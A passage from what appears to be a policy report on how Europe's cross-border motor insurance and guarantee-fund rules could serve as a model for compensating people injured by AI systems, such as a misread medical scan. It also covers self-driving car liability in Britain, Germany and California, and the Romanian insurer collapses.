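| 8 months | The Polish bureau has still not paid | €227,052 |

After the guarantee call, the Polish bureau has a month to pay without further interest. If it misses that deadline, it owes 12 percent a year from the date of the call on the whole €222,600, which already includes interest. DBGK can also add its handling fee of €3,500 to the original demand. With interest on the fee, the amount due at six months would be €226,310.

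If DBGK calls on the Polish bureau's guarantee more than 12 months after the demand, the guarantee covers only 12 months of the insurer's interest. At 18 months the insurer would owe €247,800, but DBGK could claim only €235,200 from the Polish bureau. After two years DBGK can no longer call on the guarantee, though the insurer would still owe the money.

If a correspondent had paid the cyclist, it would first have to bill the insurer and send a reminder. Between six and nine months after the original bill, it could then ask DBGK for the money. DBGK would repay the compensation and outside costs, but not the correspondent's fees or interest. This protects correspondents from the worst losses but leaves them a reason to choose their clients carefully. DBGK would have at least three months to make its own guarantee call within the 12-month limit.

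A handling bureau normally has to pay the victim before it can bill anyone. It may send interim bills when an accident leads to several claims, and it can ask for sums above €10,000 that it must block or deposit during a court case. Otherwise, the bureau has to use its own funds until the insurer reimburses it.

### Injured abroad, claiming at home

Suppose a teacher from Lyon is on holiday in Kraków when a Polish car hits her. She flies home with a photograph of the car's number plate, and her losses come to €50,000. The French bureau has no part in her claim, because no foreign vehicle has caused an accident in France.

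Her rights come from *Directive 2009/103/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009). Like the cyclist, she can claim directly against the Polish insurer, which must pay her without deducting an excess (the first part of a loss, which a policyholder agrees to bear).

She can ask the French information centre who the insurer is. For seven years after the accident, the centre must be able to give her the policy number and the names of the insurer and its claims representative in France. She can also get the owner's or usual driver's details if she has a legitimate reason, such as a loss larger than the sum insured.

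Motor insurers must appoint a claims representative in every other member state. The representative in France must be able to handle her case in French and have the authority to pay her claim in full. She may still claim directly from the insurer. The appointment doesn't change the applicable law, so Polish law would normally determine how much she gets.

The insurer or its representative has three months to respond. If it accepts liability and the teacher has put a figure on her losses, it must make a reasoned offer. If it disputes liability or the losses are still unclear, it must give a reasoned reply to each point in her claim. Member states must penalise insurers that miss the deadline, and a late offer carries interest. The same deadline applies to bureaux, so the cyclist in Berlin has this protection too.

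If the teacher hears nothing and hasn't sued the insurer, she can apply to the French compensation body. The body must act within two months, but it drops the case if the insurer sends a reasoned reply in the meantime. She may therefore wait five months before anyone else takes over. She can apply earlier if the insurer has no representative in France, or if nobody can identify the insurer within two months of the accident.

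The compensation body checks whether the insurer replied properly and on time, without judging the merits of the claim. If the insurer offers €5,000 on the last day and gives its reasons, the teacher has to negotiate or sue for more. European rules on jurisdiction let her sue the insurer in France, but she would have to argue about Polish law there. The cyclist is in a better position because DBGK itself has to settle her claim.

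The AI equivalent would be a French tourist injured in Kraków by a Polish hospital's AI system. Such cases would be uncommon, so an AI scheme could add this route later.

### Speed and complaints

The best recent figures on complaints come from Switzerland. Wernli reports that the Swiss bureau and guarantee fund received eight complaints in 2025. Together they take on about 16,000 new cases a year, which makes roughly one complaint for every 2,000 cases. Nobody applied to the compensation body because of a missed three-month deadline in 2025 or in the several years before. The two institutions also faced very few court cases.

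Wernli, who is president of both, concludes that claims handling is high quality. The figures suggest that Swiss victims get answers on time. They are weaker evidence that the offers are fair, because a victim who gets a prompt but low offer can't use the compensation body, and some victims may not know it exists. For visiting victims across Europe, Blees can cite only the fact that the latest directive left the rules unchanged, and asks whether this means the rules work well enough.

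There is less evidence on speed. Wernli says that a new computer platform and direct links to insurers have made the Swiss procedures much faster, but gives no times. The German taxi driver settled more than five years after his accident, though he had waited four years to claim and few cases go to court. The system sets short deadlines for replies and repayments, but not for the final settlement of a disputed claim.

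The bureaux find their own rules hard to read, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the procedure. In July 2024, a Council of Bureaux working group began to shorten and reorganise the Internal Regulations, which had become confusing after many small amendments. The group planned to finish by the 2026 general assembly but got an extension because it kept finding unresolved questions about what the rules meant.

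### A misread scan in Lyon

Suppose a hospital in Lyon sends its chest scans to an Irish company, whose AI system reads them using an American provider's model. The system reports one patient's scan as clear, and the hospital's doctor sends him home. Eight months later he comes back with a tumour that was visible on the scan. He needs a much larger operation, can't return to work and claims €200,000.

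The Irish company is the deployer here. If the hospital ran the system itself, the hospital would be the deployer, and its French insurer could handle the patient's claim without help from abroad.

If France and Ireland had AI bureaux that followed the motor insurance rules, much of the procedure would work unchanged. The patient would claim from the French bureau, and a French claims firm could act as the Irish insurer's correspondent. The bureau would settle under French law and bill the Irish insurer, which would have two months to pay before the French bureau could make a guarantee call. These steps concern a debt between insurers, so it matters little whether a car or a computer caused the injury.

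The bureau would need more cash on hand, though. Paying one patient means advancing €200,000 for a few months. If a faulty update had misread 300 scans with similar results, the bureau would have to pay out €60 million before it was fully reimbursed.

The bureau might also never hear about the case, because a patient who knows that he has a tumour may not know that software read his scan. Hospitals would therefore have to report suspected errors to both the patient and the bureau. The rule against inviting claims should also be dropped. If the investigation showed that the same version of the system had misread other scans, the bureau should contact those patients before their tumours grew.

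An impartial correspondent could be hard to find. A French insurer with experience of medical claims might also insure the hospital, and would then benefit from blaming the Irish system rather than the doctor. The motor rule that halves reimbursement in such cases would be worth keeping and should also cover technical experts who work for the companies involved.

### Getting the logs

After a road accident, most of the evidence is in the country where it happened. The police can measure the road, talk to witnesses and inspect the cars. In the Lyon case, the hospital has the scan and the doctor's notes. But the Irish company has the record of what its system did, and the American provider may be the only one that knows how the model had changed.

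Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts treat the log of a person's interaction with an AI system as the main evidence. Yao focuses mostly on agents that carry out long tasks, where a log can show when the agent exceeded what the user had authorised. A system that reads scans needs a simpler record: the image it received, the model's version and settings, the report it produced, and any warning it gave the doctor.

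The new Product Liability Directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, but a bureau that settles claims out of court would have no such power. Insurers could require deployers to keep logs and hand them over, but, as with other exclusions, a deployer's breach of this condition should not defeat a victim's claim.

The six-week rule for Green Card queries, which treats silence as confirmation, is a better model. If the Irish company did not produce its logs within six weeks, the French bureau could presume that the system had misread the scan. The Irish insurer would pay if the rest of the claim succeeded and could then pursue the company for losing the evidence, so both would have a reason to keep good records.

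This presumption would sometimes be unfair to a company that lost its logs through no fault of its own. It should therefore cover only what the logs would have shown. The patient would still have to prove that an accurate report would have made a difference to his health.

### Proving that the system caused the harm

An examiner can't repeat a car crash, but might be able to run the patient's scan through the same system again. This requires the exact version that read the scan, which the company may have replaced months ago, so deployers and providers would have to keep old versions available for a fixed period. A test can show that a system misses a certain kind of tumour without showing why, so the examiner would not need to explain the mistake by interpreting the neural network's internal workings. Yao argues that such interpretations are not reliable enough to serve as evidence in court.

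Even a clear mistake may not make anyone liable. Suppose the system misses 4 percent of such tumours, while experienced specialists miss 6 percent. The company could reasonably say that it had chosen a system better than the average specialist, so a claim based on fault might fail, as the careless pedestrian's claim did in Dublin. A product claim would depend on whether a system with that error rate was defective.

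The award also depends on what an earlier diagnosis would have changed. Suppose an accurate report would have given the patient a 40 percent chance of avoiding the larger operation and the €200,000 in losses that followed. A court that compensates people for a lost chance might award him €80,000, while a court that asks whether he would probably have avoided the operation would award nothing. If the chance had been 60 percent, the first court might award €120,000 and the second the full €200,000. The applicable law determines which approach the court takes, and under the motor rules the French bureau would have the final say on how to interpret that law.

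The doctor's role further complicates the claim. Yao treats AI diagnosis as a case of a person following a machine's recommendation, and would look to the law on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. Yao's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case in which lawyers filed a brief citing rulings that ChatGPT had invented. The court held the lawyers to their duty to check, and the doctor in Lyon may likewise have been careless to rely on the report alone.

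The Irish company might also argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular mistake. Yao notes that some scholars would ask only whether AI errors in general are foreseeable, which they plainly are. Yao accepts that general foreseeability helps establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't show how to divide blame between several parties. California bars companies from making a related argument, that an AI system's autonomy is a complete defence.

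The patient should not have to wait for compensation while the hospital and the company argue over who owes it. When a motor insurer and a guarantee fund disagree about which of them must compensate a victim, European law requires member states to designate one to pay first. An AI scheme could require the deployer's insurer to pay first whenever the deployer may be liable, and let it seek a contribution from the hospital's insurer later.

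The bureau's autonomy is harder to justify for technical findings than for law. DBGK decides what the cyclist is owed under German law because it knows that law better than a Polish insurer does. The French bureau has the same advantage over the Irish insurer on French law, but no special knowledge of how an AI system reads scans. A panel of experts appointed by all the bureaux could decide whether the system had made a mistake and how often it did so. Its findings would bind both bureaux, while the French bureau would still decide who was liable and how much the patient should get. If the same update had injured patients in ten countries, the panel would need to examine it only once.

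A shared panel would also help with costs. Under the motor rules, a handling bureau can reclaim what it pays outside experts but must pay its own staff out of a fee capped at €3,500, so a bureau that employed its own AI specialists would lose money on most difficult cases. Even in the German taxi case, which involved two cars and no software, the legal costs came to 89 percent of the compensation. A full technical investigation of a €4,000 AI claim could easily cost more than the claim. The bureaux would therefore do better to agree on presumptions in advance for small claims and keep the panel for serious injuries and repeated errors.

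## Recovering the money from the party at fault: self-driving cars

If the patient in Lyon wins his claim, the Irish company's insurer pays him €200,000, even if nobody has yet settled whether the Irish company, the hospital or the American provider made the mistake. The insurer then has a right of recourse, which lets it recover the money from the party responsible. The patient keeps his payment whether or not recourse succeeds. But if recourse usually fails, deployers and their insurers will pay for defects in models they didn't build.

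Self-driving cars are the only kind of AI system already covered by compulsory motor insurance, so they are the closest thing to a trial of this arrangement.

### The British rule

Under the United Kingdom's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer is liable when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself in Great Britain. The insurer owes the victim compensation in its own right, whereas an ordinary motor insurer pays only what a driver owes. Even the person in the driving seat can claim, unless the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when it should not have been.

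The purpose, according to Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead*, is to spare victims a long and expensive claim against the manufacturer. The law firm thinks a victim must prove only that the automated vehicle was at fault. The Act's word is "caused", which could change the outcome if, for example, the pedestrian with the phone steps out in front of a self-driving car that could not have stopped in time. The insurer owes her compensation, reduced for her own carelessness, if causing the accident is enough, but nothing if the car must also have driven badly. No court appears to have decided the point.

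Under section 5, once a judgment, an arbitration or an enforceable agreement has fixed what the insurer owes the victim, anyone else who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer to the same extent. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist, who accepts £150,000 from the insurer to settle quickly. If the insurer later recovers £180,000 from the manufacturer, it must give her the extra £30,000.

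Under section 5, the insurer can recover from the manufacturer only if the cyclist could have sued the manufacturer herself, usually by proving negligence or a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. This test is stricter than the one that decides whether the insurer must pay the cyclist, so the insurer bears the loss from any accident where it must pay but the manufacturer is not liable.

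### The British Acts in late 2026

The 2018 rule applies only to vehicles that the transport secretary has listed as able to drive themselves. In May 2026 the official list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain*, was still empty.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will replace the list with an authorisation system. A company, probably the manufacturer or the software developer, will be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. Journeys with nobody responsible in the driving seat will also need a licensed operator. In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the transport minister Hendy (2025) said he expected the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027 and confirmed that insurers would remain liable under the 2018 rule.

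The part of the 2024 Act on permits for driverless passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026. Companies that want to run a driverless pilot before 2027 must show a policy that covers the insurer's liability under the 2018 Act, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026).

Uber and the British software company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 under older licensing rules. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars have ordinary private hire licences, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel and stay legally responsible throughout. When the service began, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit. The Uber cars still carried drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London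 Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

Under the government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), a car whose driver keeps responsibility is not self-driving. A cyclist hit by such a car would therefore have an ordinary claim based on the driver's negligence. Eight years after Parliament passed the 2018 rule, nobody seems to have used it.

### Germany and California

Germany reaches a similar result with a much older rule. Section 7 of its Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper, roughly the person who runs it and pays for it, liable for injury and damage arising from its operation. This liability applies without fault, whether a person or a computer was driving, and the main exception is force majeure. When German lawmakers adapted the Act to automated driving, they doubled the limits on this liability to €10 million per accident for injuries and €2 million for property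 damage. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, which can then seek a contribution from a manufacturer that was also liable.

Luik and Kinkar (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability*, worry that in some EU countries nobody would be liable for an accident in a fully autonomous car, because its driver had done nothing wrong. Motor insurance would then have nothing to cover. Luik and Kinkar would adapt motor insurance to the new risks rather than create a parallel system. Germany avoids the problem by holding the car's keeper liable without fault, but Ireland's negligence rule would not prevent it.

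American states mostly rely on ordinary liability law. Crash victims usually claim from a negligent driver, or from the manufacturer if the vehicle malfunctioned (Buchanan and Myers 2023, *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles*). California requires companies with driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, which protects victims against an operator that can't pay. Victims must still prove that somebody was liable, and they generally can't sue the insurer until they have won a judgment against the company.

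| Where a self-driving car hits a cyclist | What she must show | Whom she can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, if the car is on the list | The car caused the accident while driving itself | The insurer |
| Germany | The accident arose from the car's operation | The keeper or the insurer |
| California | Someone was negligent, or the car was defective | The operator or the manufacturer |

The German rule suits an AI scheme best because the victim doesn't need to know what the software was doing at the time. In Britain, the victim must establish whether the car was driving itself, because if a human was driving, the claim requires proof that the driver was negligent. An AI version of the German rule would make the deployer liable for physical injury from a declared use, whether the system or an employee made the mistake.

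### Claims from driverless taxis

The most detailed claims data comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles*, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with human drivers' records from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

Waymo (2024) reported nine property claims and two injury claims, where human drivers would have produced 78 and 26, a reduction of 88 and 92 percent. Compared with cars built between 2018 and 2021, which have modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Waymo took part in the study and has an interest in the result, and both injury claims were still open. With so few injury claims, chance could easily have made the count four or five, though that would still be far below 26.

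Newer research measures crashes rather than claims. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile of the kind people report to the police than human drivers in the same areas. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the comparison covered about 50 million miles, and Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers had to read each incident report and judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

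*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the federal road safety agency recorded 537 crashes with injury or damage across all American operators in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Most involved property damage. The industry's estimate of all the miles the cars had ever driven also more than doubled, from 70 million in June 2024 to 145 million in May 2025, so the increase in crashes doesn't show that the cars became more dangerous. Comparing individual companies is harder because studies of crash rates depend on mileage that only some operators publish, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out.

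NAMIC, an association of American insurers, says insurers still lack credible data on how often automated cars cause claims, how serious the claims are, what causes them and what repairs cost (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

None of these figures includes a recovery by an insurer from a manufacturer. Waymo develops the driving system and also runs the taxis, so its insurer has few other companies to pursue. Services like the one in London will test recourse better, because one company supplies the software, another takes the bookings and a third built the car.

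### What can defeat recovery

Proving a defect is often the insurer's hardest task. Waymo's cars crash about a third as often as human drivers, and a car with that record can hit someone without being legally defective. The Consumer Protection Act also gives the manufacturer a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it supplied the car.

Proof depends on data that the manufacturer usually holds. An insurer needs at least to know whether the car was driving itself. The law firm DWF warns in *Clearing the road ahead* that liability will be hard to establish without time-stamped records. The 2024 Act imposed no general duty to give insurers this data. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, the British government said it would consider such a duty and might require companies to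 keep the relevant data for 39 months.

That period allows for the three years in which an injured adult can normally sue, plus three months to retrieve the data. The insurer may need the data for longer, because its two years to seek recourse start only when it settles with the victim. If a crash happened in January 2028 and the victim claimed in December 2030, the insurer would have about four months to get the data before the company could delete it, but might not settle until 2032. Injured children have until they are 21 to sue, so the records could easily be deleted before they do.

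An American case shows how much crash data can matter. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for his phone. Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, but a specialist working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Autopilot needs constant supervision, so the car was not self-driving, but an insurer pursuing a manufacturer would need the same kind of evidence.

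Under the 2018 Act, the insurer must pay an injured stranger even if the car's owner ignored a software update that he should have known was critical to safety. The insurer can then recover the money from the owner, as far as the policy allows. The policy can also exclude the owner's own injuries. This arrangement is fair to the stranger, but the right to recover may be worth little to the insurer because few car owners can repay the cost of a lifetime's care. The insurer would have a better chance of recovering the money from a taxi company that neglected updates across its fleet.

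Many claims are too small to pursue. Suppose that investigating a defect and suing the manufacturer costs £50,000, and the insurer has an even chance of winning. Ignoring any legal costs it might get back, the insurer can expect to recover £100,000 on a £200,000 claim, which justifies the expense, but only £5,000 on a £10,000 claim. Buchanan and Myers report a similar argument from the insurer Travelers, that making product liability the main route to compensation would force people into long lawsuits over minor collisions. When the insurer pays the victim first, it takes on this problem in the victim's place.

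Insurers can reduce the cost by combining claims. Fifty £10,000 claims about the same fault would be worth £500,000 and might need only one investigation. A manufacturer can also insure its own cars, as Tesla does for some customers. Buchanan and Myers note that the insurer then has no need to sue the manufacturer.

In Britain, a liability cap in a contract between companies does not necessarily limit what an insurer can recover. Suppose a taxi company licenses driving software under a contract that limits the supplier's liability to £1 million, and an accident costs £3 million. In ordinary recourse, the insurer takes over its policyholder's rights, subject to any limits the policyholder accepted, so it could recover at most £1 million from the supplier. Under section 5, the insurer has the same claim as the victim, who never signed the contract, so it can seek the full £3 million.

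### When the car, the software and the accident are in three countries

Suppose a self-driving car with Polish plates, running software made by a British company, hits the cyclist in Berlin. DBGK pays her and the Polish insurer reimburses DBGK, as before. But the bureaux guarantee only the debts between insurers and bureaux, so if the Polish insurer wants to recover the money from the British company, it has to do so without their guarantee.

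Under Rome II, the law governing the insurer's duty to pay, probably Polish law here, determines whether the insurer can take over the cyclist's claim against the software company. German law normally governs that claim and so determines what it is worth. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach in 2016 in disputes between insurers in Lithuania over accidents in Germany involving lorries and their trailers. German law determined how to divide the loss, while the law of the insurance contract determined whether the insurer could take over its policyholder's rights.

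Collecting the money could be harder than deciding which country's law applies. Since July 2025, Britain and the EU have enforced many of each other's judgments under a Hague convention. One of its tests for injury cases is that the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. The software company could argue that it made its mistake in Britain, so a German judgment might not qualify. Suing in England would be safer, even though an English judge would have to apply German law.

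If the accident happened in Leeds instead, the 2018 Act might not protect the victim, because it covers only vehicles on the British list and a Polish model might not be on it. The Green Card system would guarantee whatever the driver owed, but the driver might owe nothing if the software had made the mistake. A victim's rights under an AI scheme should therefore not depend on whether her own country has approved the foreign system that injured her.

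### A general-purpose model under a capped contract

Companies that use a general-purpose model usually accept the provider's standard terms, and small companies normally have to. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 limited each provider's total liability, with some exceptions, to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. OpenAI's terms also made customers responsible for third-party claims about the applications they built. Providers often revise these terms, and large customers can negotiate better ones.

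Suppose the Irish company in the Lyon case pays its American provider €30,000 a year under terms like these, and a defect in the model caused the missed tumour. The company's insurer has paid the patient €200,000. How much the insurer can recover depends on whose rights it takes over.

| How the insurer claims | What the provider pays | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Through the company's contract | Up to €30,000 | The insurer bears at least €170,000 |
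| Through the patient's rights | €200,000 | The provider |
| Through the patient's rights, but the company has promised to indemnify the provider | €200,000, which it can reclaim from the company | The company, or the provider if the company can't pay |
| By either route, without enough proof | Nothing | The insurer bears €200,000 |

The contract would be even less useful after the faulty update that injured 300 patients. The €30,000 limit would still apply to the total, so the insurer would recover €100 per patient.

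The patient's rights are worth far more because he never agreed to the limit, and no contract between companies could reduce his product liability claim against the provider. But an indemnity from the Irish company to the provider can cancel this benefit. If the Irish company's policy covers the indemnity, its insurer would collect €200,000 from the provider and then have to pay it back. If the policy doesn't cover it, a company with few assets could go bankrupt over a defect it had no means of finding.

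An AI scheme should copy section 5 of the British Act and give the insurer the victim's claim against the party at fault. It should also stop providers from using indemnities to pass that claim back to deployers, at least where a defect in the model caused a physical injury. Otherwise deployers would bear the cost of bad models through their premiums, and providers would have less reason to fix them.

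Providers can reasonably object that a company earning €30,000 from a customer could face claims of €60 million because of what that customer chose to do with a general-purpose model. The company might charge medical customers much more or turn them away. Two limits would make the rule easier to accept. First, the provider would owe nothing for mistakes caused by the deployer's own choices, such as using a model on a type of scan it had never been tested on. Second, contracts could still cap the provider's liability for purely financial losses, which businesses are better able to judge and insure for themselves.

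For small claims, insurers could agree with the largest providers on a fixed share that the providers would pay, so that nobody would have to prove a defect to recover a few thousand euros. This is practical because there are few such providers. It would not help with open-weight models, whose licences generally disclaim all liability. When one of those models fails, the deployer's insurer will often bear the whole loss, and it should expect this when it sells the policy.

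## Paying victims when no insurer stands behind the harm

Victims are still paid when an insurer can't recover the payment from a manufacturer. But some victims have no insurer to pay them, because the driver was uninsured, the vehicle drove off before anyone could identify it, or the insurer went bankrupt. European law requires a fund or similar body to pay in each case. Uninsured and unidentified drivers cost the Swiss fund very little, but insolvent insurers overwhelmed the Romanian one. An AI scheme would probably be more exposed to insurer insolvency than motor insurance is.

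### Uninsured and unidentified drivers

Suppose the car that hit the cyclist in Berlin had been German and its driver had let his policy lapse. Article 10 of the EU's motor insurance directive requires every member state to have a guarantee fund, which must compensate her at least up to the minimum sums for compulsory insurance. She can apply directly to the fund, which must give her a reasoned reply and can't make her prove first that the driver is unable or refuses to pay. Once the fund has paid her, it can claim the money back from the driver.

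The fund stands in for an insurer, so it normally pays only if the driver was liable. A pedestrian who stepped out in front of a careful driver in Dublin would get nothing from the Irish fund. A state may also deny compensation to a passenger who chose to get into the car, if the fund can prove the passenger knew it was uninsured.

Hit-and-run claims are easier to fake. Someone who has backed into a wall can blame a car that never existed. Article 10 therefore lets states limit or refuse compensation for property damage by unidentified vehicles, although they must still compensate injuries. They can't refuse property claims if the fund has paid anyone for significant injuries from the same accident, presumably because such injuries are much harder to fake than property damage. Even then, they may make the victim bear up to €500 of the damage.

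If an unknown driver had shattered the cyclist's hip and wrecked her €900 bicycle, she would get at least €400 for the bicycle. Germany could refuse to pay anything for the bicycle if she had escaped unhurt.

### What the Swiss fund costs

Swiss car owners pay CHF 4.20 a year for their bureau and guarantee fund together. In 2025, according to Wernli, CHF 3.80 of this went to the fund. The charges on all vehicles raised CHF 24.6 million for the two bodies.

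Only 6.5 percent of the fund's 3,353 new cases that year, or about 218, involved uninsured vehicles, and most of the rest were hit-and-runs. The fund paid out CHF 7.6 million, or about CHF 2,300 per new case, though some of the money will have gone to people injured in earlier years. The bill is small partly because nearly every Swiss vehicle is insured. If a third of drivers had no insurance, fewer people would pay for many more claims.

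Since 2024, Swiss law has required the fund to provide up to CHF 700 million over the five years after a motor insurer becomes insolvent. Its reserve for this grew by CHF 22 million in 2025, nearly three times what the fund paid to victims that year, to CHF 245.4 million. The target is CHF 700 million by 2045, and twenty more years at that rate would bring the reserve to about CHF 685 million. The Swiss authorities expect to reach the target without raising the charge, which looks reasonable as long as no insurer fails first. If a large one failed next year, the fund would have less than half of what it might owe.

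### When the insurer goes bankrupt

Suppose the Polish insurer had gone bankrupt before paying for the cyclist's hip. The 2021 directive added Articles 10a and 25a, which let victims claim from a body in the country where they live. The cyclist would claim in Germany under Article 10a, which covers accidents in the victim's home country. The teacher from Lyon whom a car hit in Kraków would claim in France under Article 25a, which covers accidents elsewhere in the EU.

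The procedure is the same for both. The German body tells its Polish counterpart and the insurer's liquidator about the claim. The German body has three months, like a solvent insurer, to give the cyclist a reasoned offer or reply. If she accepts an offer, it must pay her within three months. The Polish body then has six months from receiving the bill to repay the German one, unless the two agree otherwise in writing.

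The German body can't recover from the Polish driver anything that his failed insurer should have covered under his policy, because he already paid his premium.

The insurer's home country, which authorised it, ultimately bears the cost. If that country funds its compensation body by charging insurers, it may charge only those it authorised. This arrangement gives the country a reason to supervise its insurers properly, but a small country could face a bill out of proportion to its market. Liechtenstein introduced the same protection in 2025, with no upper limit. The Swiss fund keeps a separate reserve for this protection so that Swiss motorists don't pay for risks elsewhere in the European Economic Area. The reserve held CHF 1.6 million at the end of 2025, and a single claim for lifelong care could use it up.

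The rules have applied since 23 December 2023, according to Better Regulation's *Article 10a Protection of injured parties*. The compensation bodies negotiated two repayment agreements under the Council of Bureaux, and the European Commission published them in July 2024. They are too new to have much of a record.

An early test of Article 10a may come from Bulgaria, whose supervisor withdrew the licence of the insurer DallBogg on 9 June 2026. *Mii de români au mașinile asigurate RCA la o firmă bulgară* (Vasilache, 2026) reports that Romanians had insured more than 200,000 cars with the company and that Romania's supervisor was waiting for instructions from Bulgaria about paying claims. The duty to pay under Article 10a begins when bankruptcy or winding-up proceedings open, not when the insurer loses its licence, so victims of a failing insurer's policyholders could wait months before a compensation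 body has to pay them. An AI scheme should start the guarantee when the insurer loses its licence, and let the fund reclaim the money from the insurer if it turns out to be solvent.

### Two collapses in Romania

Romania lost two of its largest motor insurers within 18 months. City Insurance had almost 45 percent of the compulsory motor market in September 2021, according to Romania Insider's *City's collapse will make a bigger splash than Astra or Carpatica did* (2021). The Financial Supervisory Authority (ASF) withdrew the company's licence that month, according to its consumer guide, *Ghid pentru consumatori City Insurance S.A* (2021). Euroins had 27 percent of the market when it lost its licence in March 2023, according to Ghetu's *EUROINS Romania's bankruptcy appeal rejected* (2025). More than two million Euroins policies were still active when bankruptcy proceedings began that June.

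The claims went to the country's guarantee fund. XPRIMM's *ROMANIA* (2025) gives the fund's payments for 2024, the busiest year in its history:

| | City Insurance | Euroins |
|---|---|---|
| Market share at collapse | Almost 45% | 27% |
| Licence withdrawn | 17 September 2021 | 17 March 2023 |
| Payments in 2024 | 89,838 | 45,071 |
| Sum paid in 2024 | 827.8 million lei (€166.5 million) | 455.6 million lei (€92 million) |
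| Average payment | About €1,850 | About €2,040 |

By the end of that year, the two failures had produced 502,823 claims. The fund had resolved 60 percent of them, which left about 200,000 open more than three years after City lost its licence. This backlog remained even though the fund's 236 employees processed 150,882 claims in 2024, about 640 each and 57 percent more than the year before. The fund had paid out 2.6 billion lei (about €520 million) in total, which Romanian drivers are now covering through their premiums.

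The average payments suggest that most claims were for damaged cars. The fund also limits payments to 500,000 lei, or about €100,000, which may not cover a serious injury. Someone with the cyclist's €200,000 claim would get half from the fund and have to claim the rest from the failed insurer alongside its other creditors. Article 10a now requires cover at least up to the compulsory insurance limits, which are many times higher.

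The failures also affected the Romanian bureau, which must honour guarantee calls when Romanian vehicles cause accidents abroad. In 2024 the fund passed 234.7 million lei (about €47 million) to the bureau. The earlier failures of the insurers Astra and Carpatica had cost the bureau €106.7 million by June 2021, with another €37.6 million still to pay. Foreign victims of Romanian drivers may well have had better protection than Romanian victims, because they had a bureau at home to pay them first.

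### What the Romanian supervisor missed

City sold policies at very low prices that later proved unsustainable, and Euroins charged about the same, according to the China-CEE Institute's *Weekly Briefing, Vol. 50. No. 2 (RO) April 2022* (2022). In early 2021 the two companies together had about 77 percent of Romania's motor insurance contracts. An insurer that charges too little can look successful for some time, because low prices bring in customers and premiums at once, while many claims arrive later.

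After City collapsed, Euroins raised its prices sharply and added more than 500 million lei of capital, but this wasn't nearly enough. Ghetu reports that Euroins was short of capital on 30 June 2022 and again on 30 September, and needed 2.19 billion lei to restore its solvency. ASF withdrew its licence more than eight months after the June date. ASF had imposed 26 sanctions since February 2020, but the fines came to little more than 16 million lei, less than 1 percent of the missing capital.

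ASF therefore knew that Euroins was in trouble, but it seems to have missed how much debt the cheap policies were building up and how badly the guarantee fund would cope with it. Writing from the country's Competition Council, Moldovan (2024) finds in *Assessment of Romania's MTPL Market* that neither ASF nor the fund was ready for the failures. Moldovan also says that late payments hurt repair shops.

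Recovering money from the failed companies is also slow. In August 2026, the liquidator of Euroins was still asking a Bucharest court to annul the company's reinsurance contract, according to Curierul Național's *CITR obține două decizii importante în dosarul Euroins România* (2026). ASF's *Raport anual 2025* describes continuing talks with the guarantee fund about how to keep enough money for the remaining claims.

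### The same failures in AI

Each of these failures has a counterpart in AI, and the motor rules suggest who should pay.

| What went wrong | AI example | Who pays the victim | Who should bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | A ten-person company runs a medical chatbot without insurance | The fund where the victim lives | The company; if it can't pay, the fund of its home country |
| No identified deployer | An agent on a rented server damages a clinic's records and disappears | The fund where the victim lives | The same fund |
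| Insolvent insurer | A faulty update injures hundreds of patients and bankrupts the deployer's insurer | The fund where the victim lives | The equivalent fund in the insurer's home country |

Under a narrow duty to insure, uninsured deployers would make up a much larger share of cases than the 6.5 percent in Switzerland. The fund would pay their victims, as motor funds do for exempt vehicles, and then seek the money from the deployer. It could refuse to pay a business that knowingly hired an uninsured deployer for work that legally required insurance, much as motor funds can refuse to pay a passenger who knew the car was uninsured. That business's customers should still be able to claim.

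Insolvency would be more dangerous. City and Euroins failed because they had charged too little to cover many separate accidents, whereas an AI insurer could fail because of one mistake. The faulty update that misread 300 scans in Lyon would cost €60 million, enough to bankrupt a small specialist insurer, and the fund would receive all 300 claims at about the same time. The fund would also need to accept claims long after the insurer had failed, because some patients might not discover their tumours for months.

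Few companies sell AI cover, so one of them could easily reach City's share of the market. When City failed, ASF told City's customers to choose another insurer at renewal. A hospital whose AI insurer failed might not find another one, and would then have to stop using the system or break the law. The fund could prevent this by guaranteeing existing policies for a short period, perhaps 90 days, though that would add to its costs when they were already high.

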